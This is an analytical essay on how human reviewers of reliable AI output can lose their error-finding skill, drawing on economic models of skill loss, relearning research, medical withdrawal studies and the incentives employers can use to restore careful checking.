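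Making people pay for the harm they cause would correct that second drop but not the first. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of a whole economy. AI in the model learns from records of what workers have done, so each worker who relies on AI makes the data a little worse for everyone else. The economy can settle into a state where one group is highly skilled and another depends entirely on AI. Even a planner who accounts for the damage to the data does not eliminate the trap.

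All of these decision-makers also know how much skill their workers have, which few real managers do. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Bondi and Johnson, 2026) finds that standard productivity measures can overstate the long-term benefits of AI because they miss changes in skill. A manager who cares about the next twenty years but sees only this year's output may therefore act much like one who doesn't care about the future.

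## From one reviewer to an organisation or profession

A manager can ask an engineer who has lost her skill to practise again, but not one who has retired. In the models of a single reviewer, skill decays towards zero without ever reaching it, so practice can always bring some of it back. A profession's skill can reach exactly zero, because its skilled members leave.

Suppose a profession has 600 expert reviewers whose 30-year careers are evenly staggered, so each year 20 retire and 20 new experts replace them. A trainee becomes an expert by working beside one for five years, and each expert takes one trainee at a time. Then a reliable AI arrives and training stops. If training resumes after 10 years, 400 experts remain, and they can bring the number back to 600 in five years. If it resumes after 20 years, 200 remain, half of them too close to retirement to finish training anyone, and rebuilding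 takes about 20 years. After 25 years, 100 experts are still working, but none will stay long enough to train a successor, so the loss is permanent even though the profession can still do some reviewing.

Newcomers may already be getting scarcer. *Borrowed expertise* (Brookings, 2026) cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 16 percent relative to other workers. In August 2026 the same economists put the gap at 19 percent. The commentary also cites Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of 280,000 firms, which found that those adopting AI cut junior hiring mostly by no longer recruiting at entry level. It extrapolates from such figures to forecast a shortage of experts in 20 years, but firms could instead train fewer people more thoroughly.

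Experts pass on much of what they know by working with novices. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a 2025 model by Ide in which firms that automate entry-level tasks disrupt this learning and slow long-term growth. Written material can replace only part of what novices learn from experts. For example, a collection of the AI's past mistakes helps a trainee less once the AI starts making different ones.

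Companies also adjust staffing to how quickly reviewers work. At 40 minutes per change, twelve engineers can carefully read 144 changes in an eight-hour day. If they only skim, at five minutes per change, two engineers can handle the same number. Once the company has cut the team to two, those engineers can carefully read only 24 changes a day, even if both have kept all their skill and want to use it.

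### Lessons from unemployment

Labour economists have studied a similar problem for decades. *Loss of skill during unemployment and the persistence of employment shocks* (Pissarides, 1992) describes how employers' decisions prolong the effect of a temporary fall in employment. People who lose their jobs lose some of their skill, so a firm with a vacancy is more likely to meet a less skilled applicant. Firms therefore create fewer jobs, unemployment lasts longer, and more people lose skill.

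Suppose a firm spends 8 on creating and filling a job. A skilled worker then brings in 10, and one who has lost her skill brings in 5. If the firm can't tell them apart before hiring, the job is worth creating only if at least 60 percent of applicants are still skilled. If the share falls to 50 percent, the firm won't create the job, so even skilled applicants lose the chance of work. Similarly, a company that expects few applicants to be able to find faults may design its process without a careful human check, which leaves a capable reviewer with nowhere to practise.

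Ljungqvist and Sargent (1997), in *The European Unemployment Dilemma*, look at the workers' decisions instead. In their model, a laid-off worker's benefits stay fixed at about 70 percent of her last earnings while her skill, on a scale from 1 to 2, declines. A worker who earned the maximum of 2 gets 1.4. If her skill falls to 1, no job will at first pay her more than 1, which is less than her benefits. She may still accept a job because working rebuilds her skill, but only if it pays at least 0.93. She searches at just 6 percent of full intensity.

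They simulate a shock in which 20 times the usual number of workers lose their jobs and all their accumulated skill within two weeks. Unemployment jumps by about 16 percentage points whether or not the economy pays benefits. It soon falls again in the economy without benefits but falls slowly in the one with them, where at one point half of the unemployed have been out of work for at least a year. Both economies eventually return to their old unemployment rates, so this is slow recovery and not hysteresis in the strict sense.

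In a second experiment, layoffs regularly destroy skill. In the most turbulent case, unemployment rises from 7 to 15 percent with benefits but falls slightly without them. Benefit rules that did little harm in calm times therefore become harmful when conditions change.

The parallel with reviewers is close in one respect. Once a reviewer has lost skill, the same reward can stop being enough, just as the same benefits can make the available work unattractive to a worker who has lost skill.

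The analogy with unemployment is weaker on how people lose skill. Ljungqvist and Sargent found that gradual decay during unemployment was too slow to explain much long-term unemployment, and that their result depended on sudden losses of skill at layoff. In the calm version of their model, unemployment lasts about 13 weeks on average, and a worker loses only one or two of 20 steps of skill in that time. Losing all 20 takes nearly four years. A reviewer can easily skim for that long, so gradual decay could matter more for her.

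A reviewer's loss of skill is also harder to see than an unemployed worker's, which shows up in worse job offers. The reviewer keeps her job and salary, and other people suffer from the errors she misses. She loses her skill while employed, whereas an unemployed worker rebuilds skill by taking a job.

*An endogenous skill loss model of long-term unemployment* (Acemoglu, 1992) is closer to her situation. In this model, unemployed people can keep their skills only if they invest in maintaining them. If employers can't observe who has done so, their beliefs can become self-fulfilling. In one possible outcome, the long-term unemployed don't invest, lose their skills and find work less easily. Likewise, an engineer who uses her own time to practise finding faults gains little if employers assume that nobody has kept the skill. A test with planted errors would let her prove that she has.

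### How pressure for output crowds out practice

An organisation can also become less capable even if nobody leaves. *The Capability Trap* describes a common pattern in which pressure for quick results leads people to work harder and spend less time on maintenance and learning. Their performance then falls, which increases the pressure.

Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, studied two software organisations that developed very differently in similar settings. Rahmandad's earlier *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development* describes fieldwork at a large IT company and draws on 70 interviews about two products, Alpha and Beta. Alpha had a promising start but then suffered delays and poor quality, while Beta came out on time and worked well.

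Rahmandad and Repenning explain such differences with what they call the adaptation trap. Managers search for the best workload by adjusting it and watching the results. Extra work raises output immediately, but the problems it causes appear only after managers have overloaded the team, when customers report faults and engineers have to build on poor code.

An invented example shows the effect of the delay. A team has 480 hours a week. Each feature takes 8 hours to write and 2 to check, and causes 2 hours of repairs a year later, so the team can produce 40 features a week. Its manager asks for 50, and the engineers make time by dropping the checks. This works for a year, but each unchecked feature later needs 6 hours of repairs instead of 2. In the second year, repairs take up 300 hours a week and output falls to about 22 features. If the team started checking again, output would fall further,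 to 18, and recover only a year later, so a manager with impatient customers might refuse to bring back the checks. If the engineers had also become worse at finding faults, recovery would take longer.

This example has no tipping point, but *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning, 2016) finds one in a model of firms that put off long-term investment to meet earnings targets. A firm can do this with few lasting consequences if its capability is above a certain threshold, but below that threshold the same behaviour can start an accelerating decline. A company might therefore cancel its reviewers' practice time in several busy quarters, see no harm, and wrongly conclude that doing so is always safe.

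The fieldwork covered only two products and did not involve AI agents. With a reliable AI, managers might get even less warning than Alpha's managers did, because customers could report fewer faults while the reviewers lost their skill.

### When shared knowledge depends on individual effort

Reviewers also rely on knowledge that many people have built up together, such as which kinds of code tend to fail. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model what happens to this general knowledge when AI gives people good advice about their own cases. In their model, a person's effort to learn produces knowledge of her own case and a little general knowledge. She benefits only from the knowledge of her own case, because what she adds to general knowledge is too small to make a difference to her. For example, an engineer who diagnoses a rare bug gets her own system working again, but publishing an explanation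 mostly helps other people. Good advice from an AI gives her less reason to make the effort, so she adds less to general knowledge.

If X is the stock of general knowledge, e is each person's effort and N is the number of people who pool what they learn, the next period's stock X′ follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λNe) + Σ²

The constant λ sets how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² sets how fast that knowledge goes out of date. Effort depends on X, the stock of general knowledge, because under the model's assumptions, knowing one's own case is useless without general knowledge. When X shrinks, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people add even less to the stock.

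Whether the stock of knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1 percent. When little knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, the effort people make shrinks faster than the effort needed, and a small stock disappears. If ε is below 4, any stock above zero eventually reaches a single long-run level, although a more accurate AI lowers that level.

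An elasticity above 4 is a strong response, since a 10 percent fall in the return to learning would make people reduce their learning by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity.

The table shows solutions to the equations for an elasticity of 5 and invented values of the other parameters. An AI accuracy of 1 means the AI's advice is as precise as what a person already knows about her own case without any effort. Stocks are shown as percentages of the highest possible level.

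| AI accuracy | Stock needed to avoid collapse | Long-run stock if it avoids collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 79% |
| 0.45 | 8% | 49% |
| Above 0.51 | Collapses from any level | None |

A community can still sustain almost a quarter of the maximum stock when accuracy is just below 0.51, but just above that threshold the stock eventually falls to zero. If twice as many people pool what they learn, the threshold rises to about 0.68.

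Acemoglu and colleagues propose a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. In the example, a stock of 5 percent would disappear if the AI's accuracy were 0.45 but would grow without AI. A moratorium could therefore save it, and people could use the AI again once the stock had grown enough. If the stock had fallen below 0.1 percent, even a permanent ban would not restore it.

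Professions can also protect themselves by requiring a minimum amount of learning. According to the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a research summary, in professions with mandatory training AI erodes collective knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. A licence that required reviewers to keep practising might limit the loss in the same way.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. This is already wrong in fields such as mathematics, where AI can produce new results and a computer can check them. In an extension that allows for such contributions, the stock of general knowledge can still settle at a low level but no longer falls to zero. That would help people who rely on the AI's advice more than it would help oversight, because a profession could have excellent records, all written by AI, and still have nobody who could tell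 whether they were right.

The evidence so far concerns contributions to shared knowledge more than the knowledge itself. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the model's first step, but it does not show that programmers know less or that a smaller stock of shared answers makes them less willing to learn.

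### A population that learns together or not at all

Krakauer, whose individual model has a hysteresis loop in the availability of a tool, also describes a population in which each person either learns a skill or leaves the task to the tool. The share y who have learned it changes according to

dy/dt = y(1 − y) · (cost of relying on the tool − cost of learning)

The burden of learning is fixed, but the burden of relying on the tool depends on how often it fails. Krakauer assumes that the tool fails more often when more people are competent, because a tool with few users becomes less reliable.

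With one set of values from the paper, learning the skill costs 11.2. When everybody relies on the tool, it never fails, and relying on it costs each person 1.6. When everybody has learned the skill, the tool fails 60 percent of the time, and relying on it would cost about 13. The skill dies out if fewer than 41 percent of people are competent, while above that share everyone eventually learns it.

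Two assumptions produce these absorbing states, which a population cannot leave once it has reached them. The factor y(1 − y) describes people who copy one another, so nobody takes up an option that no one else uses. The assumption about failures makes each option more attractive as it becomes more common. Without that second assumption, the population would move towards whichever option had the better payoff, wherever it started.

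Neither assumption clearly fits AI review. An engineer can learn to find faults even if none of her colleagues can. More users may well make an AI product more reliable, but an AI that depends on skilled people to find its mistakes could get worse as those people disappear. If we reverse the assumption about reliability, so that the failure rate rises from 0 to 60 percent as competence disappears, the model has no tipping point. The population settles at 59 percent competent, whatever share was competent at the start.

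Krakauer writes that a society can be trapped in dependence even where broad competence would be preferable, but the equations don't support this. Universal dependence is stable only if relying on the tool is then less of a burden than learning, so everyone has a smaller burden than if they had all learned the skill. Dependence is a trap only if it has drawbacks that the equations leave out, such as harm to patients from errors that nobody catches.

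### What could keep the skill alive

A company that has lost its reviewers can hire replacements from other companies only if those companies have kept training people. Brookings warns that if every firm in an industry stops hiring juniors, none of them will find senior staff later, and no firm can solve this alone. Singh and colleagues showed that a firm may train less when a rival could benefit from the training, so competition for workers doesn't reliably prevent this shortage.

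Simulators can supply the faults that a reliable AI rarely makes. A reviewer who reads 12 simulated changes a day, one in five of them faulty, sees more than two faults a day instead of about a dozen a year. But experts have to create realistic faults and notice when the AI starts to make new kinds of mistakes. Without such experts, reviewers would become good at finding the faults of earlier systems rather than those of the current one.

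AI could also do some of the teaching. In the Brookings commentary, a university professor accepts that an AI tutor could in principle help people develop expertise, but sees students using AI to get answers instead. An employer could require trainees to find a fault before the AI explains it. But a trainee taught only by the AI she will later check may never learn about the mistakes it cannot recognise.

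Retained specialists would provide an independent source of knowledge. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the knowledge-collapse model lacks overlapping generations, and that including an older generation would change its conclusions about stability. But older experts make a difference only if they teach. The profession of 600 reviewers had overlapping generations and still lost its skill because training stopped.

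Suppose the profession had instead kept 60 experts of all ages in practice and trained two replacements a year. When it needed 600 again, those 60 and the people they trained could reach that number in about 20 years. This reserve would prevent a permanent loss, but ten years into the rebuilding the profession would have only 180 experts to do the work of 600.

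## Does lost skill come back?

Rebuilding the profession in that example takes 20 years because its new experts start as novices. A reviewer who once had the skill may recover it much sooner. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says deskilling is in principle the easiest to remedy of three harms AI can do to learners, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced. It adds that the loss is easy to notice because people's test results get worse. That is true only where somebody tests them without the AI.

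### Savings in relearning

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his experiments on memory in 1885, measured what was left of a memory by how quickly he could relearn it. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula for this measure, called savings:

Q = (L − Lₜ) / L

Here L is the time the first learning took, and Lₜ is the time relearning takes after an interval t. Someone who can't recall any items from a list but relearns it in half the original time scores zero on a recall test and has savings of 0.5.

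Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after intervals of up to 31 days. After the longest interval, relearning still took about a fifth less time than the original learning. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* mentions an early replication with intervals of up to 120 days. Memorizing nonsense syllables is very different from gaining years of experience with code, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much time a reviewer would save when relearning.

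The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork later proposed an explanation for savings. In their theory of disuse, storage strength is how thoroughly a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily they can recall it now. Disuse lowers retrieval strength but leaves storage strength intact, and practice restores retrieval strength faster when storage strength is high. A test of unaided detection measures only what a reviewer can do today, so it can fail to show that a former expert would regain the skill faster than a novice would learn it.

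The worked model leaves out this advantage, so a reviewer at the 10 percent floor needs about 28 months of full practice to reach 70 percent, whether or not she has reached that level before. With savings of 0.75, a former expert would need 7 months.

Fast relearning does not remove the trap, because her first checks would still take more effort than they are worth to her, but it makes getting her out much easier. At an error rate of 10 percent, her employer would have to require careful checking for about three weeks, instead of nearly three months, before it became worth her effort. Foresight also helps more. If she looks ten months ahead and knows how quickly she will improve, she resumes checking at an error rate of about 3.2 percent instead of 5.5.

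Krakauer connects the Bjorks' distinction between storage strength and retrieval strength with hysteresis. A skill with high storage strength but low retrieval strength is latent, and it returns if the tool is withdrawn before too much is lost. Krakauer's equations use a single number for each person's skill, so they don't include this distinction. A fuller model would need a second number, and evidence on whether storage strength survives years without practice.

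### Retention is not retraining time

To calculate savings for a professional skill, researchers need to know how long people took to learn it and how long they took to regain it after a break. Several studies of surgical training instead measure how much skill is left after the break.

In *Objective measurement of retention of laparoscopic skills*, Rahimi, Hardon and colleagues (2023) had 29 first-year surgical residents from 12 Dutch hospitals do two keyhole-surgery tasks on a training box before a basic course, directly after it and four months later. At four months the residents were still faster and used less force than before the course, but on at least one task they were slower and used more force than directly after it. In *Retention of laparoscopic psychomotor skills after a structured training program*, Hiemstra and colleagues retested seven novices after a year. Some of the novices'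 skills had deteriorated, but all remained better than before training.

The speed of the loss varies a lot. The review *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports that the earliest documented decay in surgical skills came after 11 weeks. In one study it covers, residents had an error rate of 73 percent at four months and 93 percent at six months, but that study gave no test of statistical significance.

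These results fit better with a model in which skill falls towards a floor above the untrained level than with one in which it quickly falls to nothing. If the floor is high enough, the trap disappears. But the participants were beginners who had taken short courses, and handling instruments is a different kind of skill from spotting a fault. The results also don't show how many sessions the residents would have needed to get back to their best.

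Gan and Gan write that researchers still have to measure how long effective training takes to restore the ability to check work. Regulators require some people returning to duty to complete set hours of supervised practice, but those requirements are not evidence of how long recovery takes. In the study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. But the study tested what pilots could do that day, which depends on retrieval strength, and did not test whether the more experienced pilots would relearn faster.

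### Minutes or days of AI use, then none

When people lose access to an AI, their performance usually drops at once because they no longer have its help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a framework for studying how people check factual claims, separates this drop from the effect of past AI use. The "tool-removal cost" is the difference between people's performance with and without the AI at the same point in time. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the difference in later unaided performance between people who practised in different ways.

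Suppose reviewers who have worked with an AI catch 90 percent of faults with it and 60 percent without it, while colleagues who practised without AI catch 70 percent. The reviewers' 30-point drop when the AI is removed could be just as large if nobody had lost any skill. The 10-point gap between them and their colleagues comes from their different practice, but it may exist because the colleagues improved. Showing that the reviewers got worse requires an earlier test of how well they did without AI.

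Many of the experiments are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI during sessions of about 10 to 15 minutes, removed it without warning and tested them immediately. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, people who had used AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems and skipped 10 percent, compared with 77 percent solved and 7 percent skipped among people who had never had it. The earlier experiment found a larger gap, with 57 percent solved against 74 percent, but its exclusion rule probably removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.

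Skipping problems explains at most about half of the six-point gap, and that assumes people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest need not be lost ability, since pay did not depend on correct answers and participants had no financial reason to try hard. Repeating the experiment with a generous bonus for each solution would help separate lost ability from low effort.

Other short experiments found no harm. In the randomised experiment *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had just used AI did no worse without it, and those with less education did slightly better than similar people who had never had it. Trattner also cites a study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people with a decision task while they used it but had no detectable effect afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people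 who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

Longer follow-ups exist for creative work. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 31 students used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days while 30 others worked alone. Both groups were tested without ChatGPT the next day and again about a month later. The former users' creativity fell back to about the other group's level, but not below it. After a month, their ideas were still more alike than the other group's, with an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33. They seem to have kept a habit after they stopped using ChatGPT, but we can't tell from one late test whether it was permanent or slowly fading.

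A crossover design, in which people switch between working with and without AI, could show more. Jolakoski and colleagues describe one by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, some of them with an AI. Eighteen then returned for one more session and switched conditions. The AI users had about an hour of exposure before the switch, and one session afterwards can't show how skill recovers over time.

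Barcaui's trial gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after an assignment. That interval is better, but the trial measures learning rather than skill loss. ScienceAlert reports that students who had used ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10, while the others averaged 6.85.

### Outages and long exposure

An outage or ban takes AI away from people who did not volunteer for an experiment. Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, about four months after its release. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that compared the work of Italian GitHub users in the four days before and after the ban. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work, though less experienced users improved. Four days is too short to rebuild a skill, so that improvement more likely came from a change in how they worked. The study also measured output, not the ability to find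 errors. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers experienced working without a language model, which helps explain reliance but does not test skill.

Studies with longer exposure to AI tend not to include a period when people stop using it. Trattner summarises a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items, tested immediately after they had used an AI, declined from week to week. The study had no group that went without AI for the four weeks. Another study, by Strömberg and colleagues, used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that closed-book exam scores fell after students adopted AI. Students took the exams without AI, but those who go back to using it afterwards have not stopped, so the result can't show whether their scores would recover if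 they did.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is removed

The most informative withdrawal study is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through three phases: before they used a detection AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor did between 69 and 312 of them with the AI. On average, the last phase came about four months after the AI phase for experienced doctors and about six months after it for the others.

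The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before the AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

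Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline at the four Polish centres, where doctors were still using AI for about half their procedures, may disappear once the AI is gone. Their trial is compatible with this but doesn't show it, because the doctors in the trial did no unaided procedures during the AI phase. Their skill may have fallen and then recovered, or it may never have fallen. The experienced doctors also did not find significantly more polyps with the AI, so they may not have relied on it much.

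The trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their individual results mean little.

It is also unclear how much skill the Polish doctors had to recover. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that their number of adenomas per colonoscopy and their detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. Okumura's three-year study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), can't show whether skill recovers, because its doctors never went through a period without AI. According to its abstract, the hospital had installed the AI in half of its endoscopy units and divided patients equally between the two halves. Testing the same 19 Polish doctors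 several months after switching off their AI would be a more direct check.

### Has anyone seen two thresholds?

Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of the model of tool use and rates the support for two stable states as "moderate; indirect".

Krakauer proposes testing for hysteresis by raising and then lowering a tool's availability. None of the AI studies above does this fully, but the Norwegian trial does part of it, taking the same doctors from no AI to regular AI and back to none. In Krakauer's model, however, even a person whose skill has collapsed recovers when availability drops below 0.38, so recovery at zero would be expected with or without hysteresis. A test would have to measure skill at levels in between, where the model's prediction depends on whether availability has risen or fallen. At an availability of 0.6, for example, skill should be 0.99 after a rise and 0.19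 after a fall.

Krakauer's test can also give a false positive if the experimenter changes the share of delegated work too fast. Suppose an experimenter steadily raises the share of work that reviewers leave to an AI from zero to 100 percent over one year, then lowers it again over the next. At the worked model's speed of learning and forgetting, each share leads to a single long-run level of skill. Reviewers who delegate half their work would eventually detect 50 percent of errors. Yet in this experiment they detect 85 percent at the halfway mark on the way up and 60 percent on the way down. A graph of skill against delegation would show a loop, but only because skill lags behind the changes in delegation.

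The experimenter can solve this by stopping at the halfway mark and waiting. If skill is only slow to change, both figures will drift towards 50 percent, and the gap between them will halve about every 14 months. If there are two stable states, the gap will remain. The experimenter would also have to let reviewers choose how much to delegate, because setting that share for them removes the feedback that could produce a second state.

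### A study that could separate slow recovery from hysteresis

Gan and Gan propose a design that would make a good first half of such a study. An organisation gives a checking tool to its teams in random order, so at any date some teams have used it for much longer than others. Researchers repeatedly test how many errors people find without the tool, and randomly assign some teams to extra training. This design could show whether the tool causes a loss of skill and whether training prevents it. It doesn't show what happens when the old conditions return, because every team eventually gets the tool and keeps it.

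The second half of the experiment would restore those conditions for everyone. Suppose some engineers have reviewed a nearly perfect agent for three years and others for three months, and tests confirm that the first group now finds far fewer faults. The researchers then plant faults in one out of ten changes for both groups, pay everyone the same for each fault they find, and tell everyone the true error rate so that outdated beliefs don't keep anyone from checking. Half of each group can choose how carefully to check from the start, while the other half must check every change carefully for six months before they can choose.

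Every few months, the engineers take an unaided test with new faults, enough time and a large bonus for each find, so that a low score reflects a lack of skill, not effort. The tests should also include sound code, because someone who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give only a rough measure of one person's ability, so the study needs large groups or long tests. Trattner warns that taking a test is also practice. The researchers could limit this by testing a different random part of each group each time.

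| What happens under the same conditions | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Long-exposure engineers with a free choice resume checking, and their skill rises towards the others' | Recovery is slow, but present incentives are enough |
| They don't resume, while those who had to practise regain skill and keep checking afterwards | Both states are stable at this level of pay, as hysteresis requires |
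| Those who had to practise regain skill but then stop, while short-exposure engineers carry on | Six months was too short to cross the basin boundary, or an old habit has survived |
| Everyone with a free choice eventually stops, whatever their history | Only the dependent state is stable at this level of pay |
| Those who had to practise regain little skill | The skill is hard to rebuild, or checking is the wrong kind of practice |

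The researchers could tell the first two outcomes apart within six months, long before detection recovers to 90 percent, by checking whether it rises or falls among the engineers with a free choice. In the worked model, a reviewer who detects 17 percent of errors when the error rate returns to 10 percent reaches about 36 percent after six months of careful checking. If she doesn't check, she drops to about 15 percent.

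Group averages could hide the answer, though. If half of these engineers recover fully and the other half don't recover at all, the average will look like slow or partial recovery. The researchers should compare each person's skill on one test with how much it has changed by a later test, at least for a subgroup that takes every test. If there are two stable states, people above some level of skill should improve and people below it should decline, whereas if there is only one, everyone should move towards the same level.

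If the second outcome occurs, the researchers could then measure the two thresholds by raising the reward by different amounts for randomly chosen engineers who have not resumed, and later returning it to its old level. In the worked model, a reviewer with a 17 percent detection rate resumes when the reward for a find rises from $50 to about $59. Once practice has rebuilt her skill, she continues after the reward returns to $50, and would stop only if it fell to about $11.

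Adding a group of trainees would also make it possible to measure savings, which is how much less practice it takes to relearn a skill than to learn it the first time. If former experts whose detection rate has dropped to 20 percent need two months of required practice to reach 60 percent, and trainees who start at 20 percent need eight months, the experts have saved three quarters of the time. If both groups need eight months, the experts had retained little of their old skill.

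## When restoring incentives is no longer enough

An employer can offer a reviewer more money to start checking carefully again. In the worked model, a careful check costs the reviewer $1, and she stopped when the AI's error rate fell to 2 percent because each error she found was worth only $50 to her. If the error rate stays at 2 percent, how much her employer must offer depends on how long she has gone without practice.

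### How the necessary reward rises

At skill s, a careful check finds an error with probability 0.02 × s, so the reward for finding one must be at least $50 ÷ s. The last column of the table shows how long she would then need to practise to detect 80 percent of errors.

| Months since she stopped | Unaided detection | Reward per find that restarts checking | Months of full practice to reach 80% |
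|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $56 | 0 |
| 12 | 54% | $93 | 26 |
| 24 | 34% | $147 | 34 |
| 36 | 23% | $215 | 38 |
| 48 | 17% | $290 | 40 |
| At the floor | 10% | $500 | 42 |

An employer who acts at once needs to add only $6 to the old reward, while one who waits two years has to nearly triple it. With M for the ceiling on her skill, f for the floor and k for the decay rate, the reward needed after t months is

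b(t) = c / (e · [f + (M − f) · exp(−kt)])

If the employer will pay at most B per find, solving for t gives the deadline after which money alone fails:

T = (1/k) · ln[(M − f) / (c/(eB) − f)]

The term c/(eB) is her effort threshold at the highest reward allowed. If that reward is limited to $150, the threshold is one third and the deadline is about 25 months. A $300 limit extends the deadline to about 50 months, and a limit of $500 or more removes it, because she would then check even at the floor. If the limit is below $56, the reward is too small to make her check even on the first day. The deadline also depends on the assumed decay rate. With the 48-day half-life that Krakauer fitted for cognitive skills, the deadline under the $150 limit would be about 12 weeks.

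An employer might set the limit at $150 because that is what an escaped error costs it. But paying $500 to prevent a $150 loss can still be worthwhile, because each check also rebuilds the reviewer's skill. Suppose her skill is at the floor and the employer lowers the reward as she improves, so that a check always earns her $1 on average. Her first checks each prevent 30 cents of harm, so the employer loses 70 cents on each. Once she is back at full skill, each check prevents $2.70 of harm, and the employer gains $1.70. Her checks start to prevent more harm than they cost after about seven months, and the employer recovers its early losses after about 15.

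### Careful reading that still misses errors

A reward can also restart careful checking and still leave oversight weak. After a 12-month lapse, $93 gets the reviewer to read everything again, but at first she finds only 54 percent of errors. If she closes 5 percent of the gap to her ceiling each month, she needs about 26 months to reach 80 percent. A former expert who relearns four times as fast would need a little over six months.

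Suppose she handles 1,000 items a month, and 20 of them contain an error. In the first month she misses about nine errors, while a practised reviewer would miss two. By the time she reaches 80 percent, she has missed about 100 more errors than a practised reviewer would have.

A higher reward does not fix this in the model, because she is already checking every item. A real reviewer might look longer if she earned more, but she would still miss faults she no longer recognises. Her manager may not notice, since she spends more time on each item and writes more comments than she did when she was skimming.

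The employer therefore needs backup while she relearns. Two reviewers who each find 54 percent of errors would together find 79 percent if they missed errors independently. But people who learned the same trade and neglected it in the same way probably miss many of the same errors, so the real figure would be lower.

### Paying for finds, paying for effort and requiring practice

A reward for each error found stops working as the reviewer's skill falls, because she earns it only when she succeeds. The employer could instead pay her for each careful check, whatever she finds, or require her to practise during paid hours. The table compares the three schemes at an error rate of 2 percent.

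| What the employer offers | Amount needed at 90% detection | Amount needed at 10% detection | What the employer has to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward per error found | $56 per find | $500 per find | That the reported error is real |
| Pay per careful check | $1 per check | $1 per check | That she read the item carefully |
| Required practice | Paid working time | The same paid working time | That she practised and learned from it |

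Only the reward per find makes her incentive depend on her skill. With her skill at its floor, she would earn that reward about once in 500 checks, so a reviewer who dislikes risk would want even more than $500 per find.

Paying for effort doesn't make unskilled review cheaper. When the reviewer's skill is at its floor, the employer spends $500 in check payments for every error she catches, the same as under the reward per find. But paying for effort keeps her checking, so her skill recovers and the cost per error falls towards $56.

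If the employer plants an error in one item in ten, as Yin and colleagues propose, a reward of about $9 is enough at full skill and about $83 at the skill floor. Many employers could afford the larger reward, but the necessary reward still rises ninefold as skill fades.

Careful reading is hard to verify. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. But they warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the measures. A reviewer paid $1 for each item she keeps open for ten minutes, for example, can leave it open while she does something else.

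Required practice partly solves this problem, because the employer chooses the cases and knows the answers. The employer can compare each reviewer's results with her own earlier ones, so a reviewer whose skill has faded gets credit for improving. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers who miss planted errors should take a break, rotate to other work or retrain. A poor result then leads to practice, whereas under a reward per find it lowers the reviewer's pay and weakens her reason to try.

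### What bonuses changed in an experiment

Bonuses can change how much people rely on an AI within minutes, as Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues found in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026). They start from a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own at an effort cost λ. She earns γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, she accepts the AI's answer when

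P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a reviewer earns 6 pence for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out her own answer. She then accepts the AI's answer unless she is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI. She defers too often even though she knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are.

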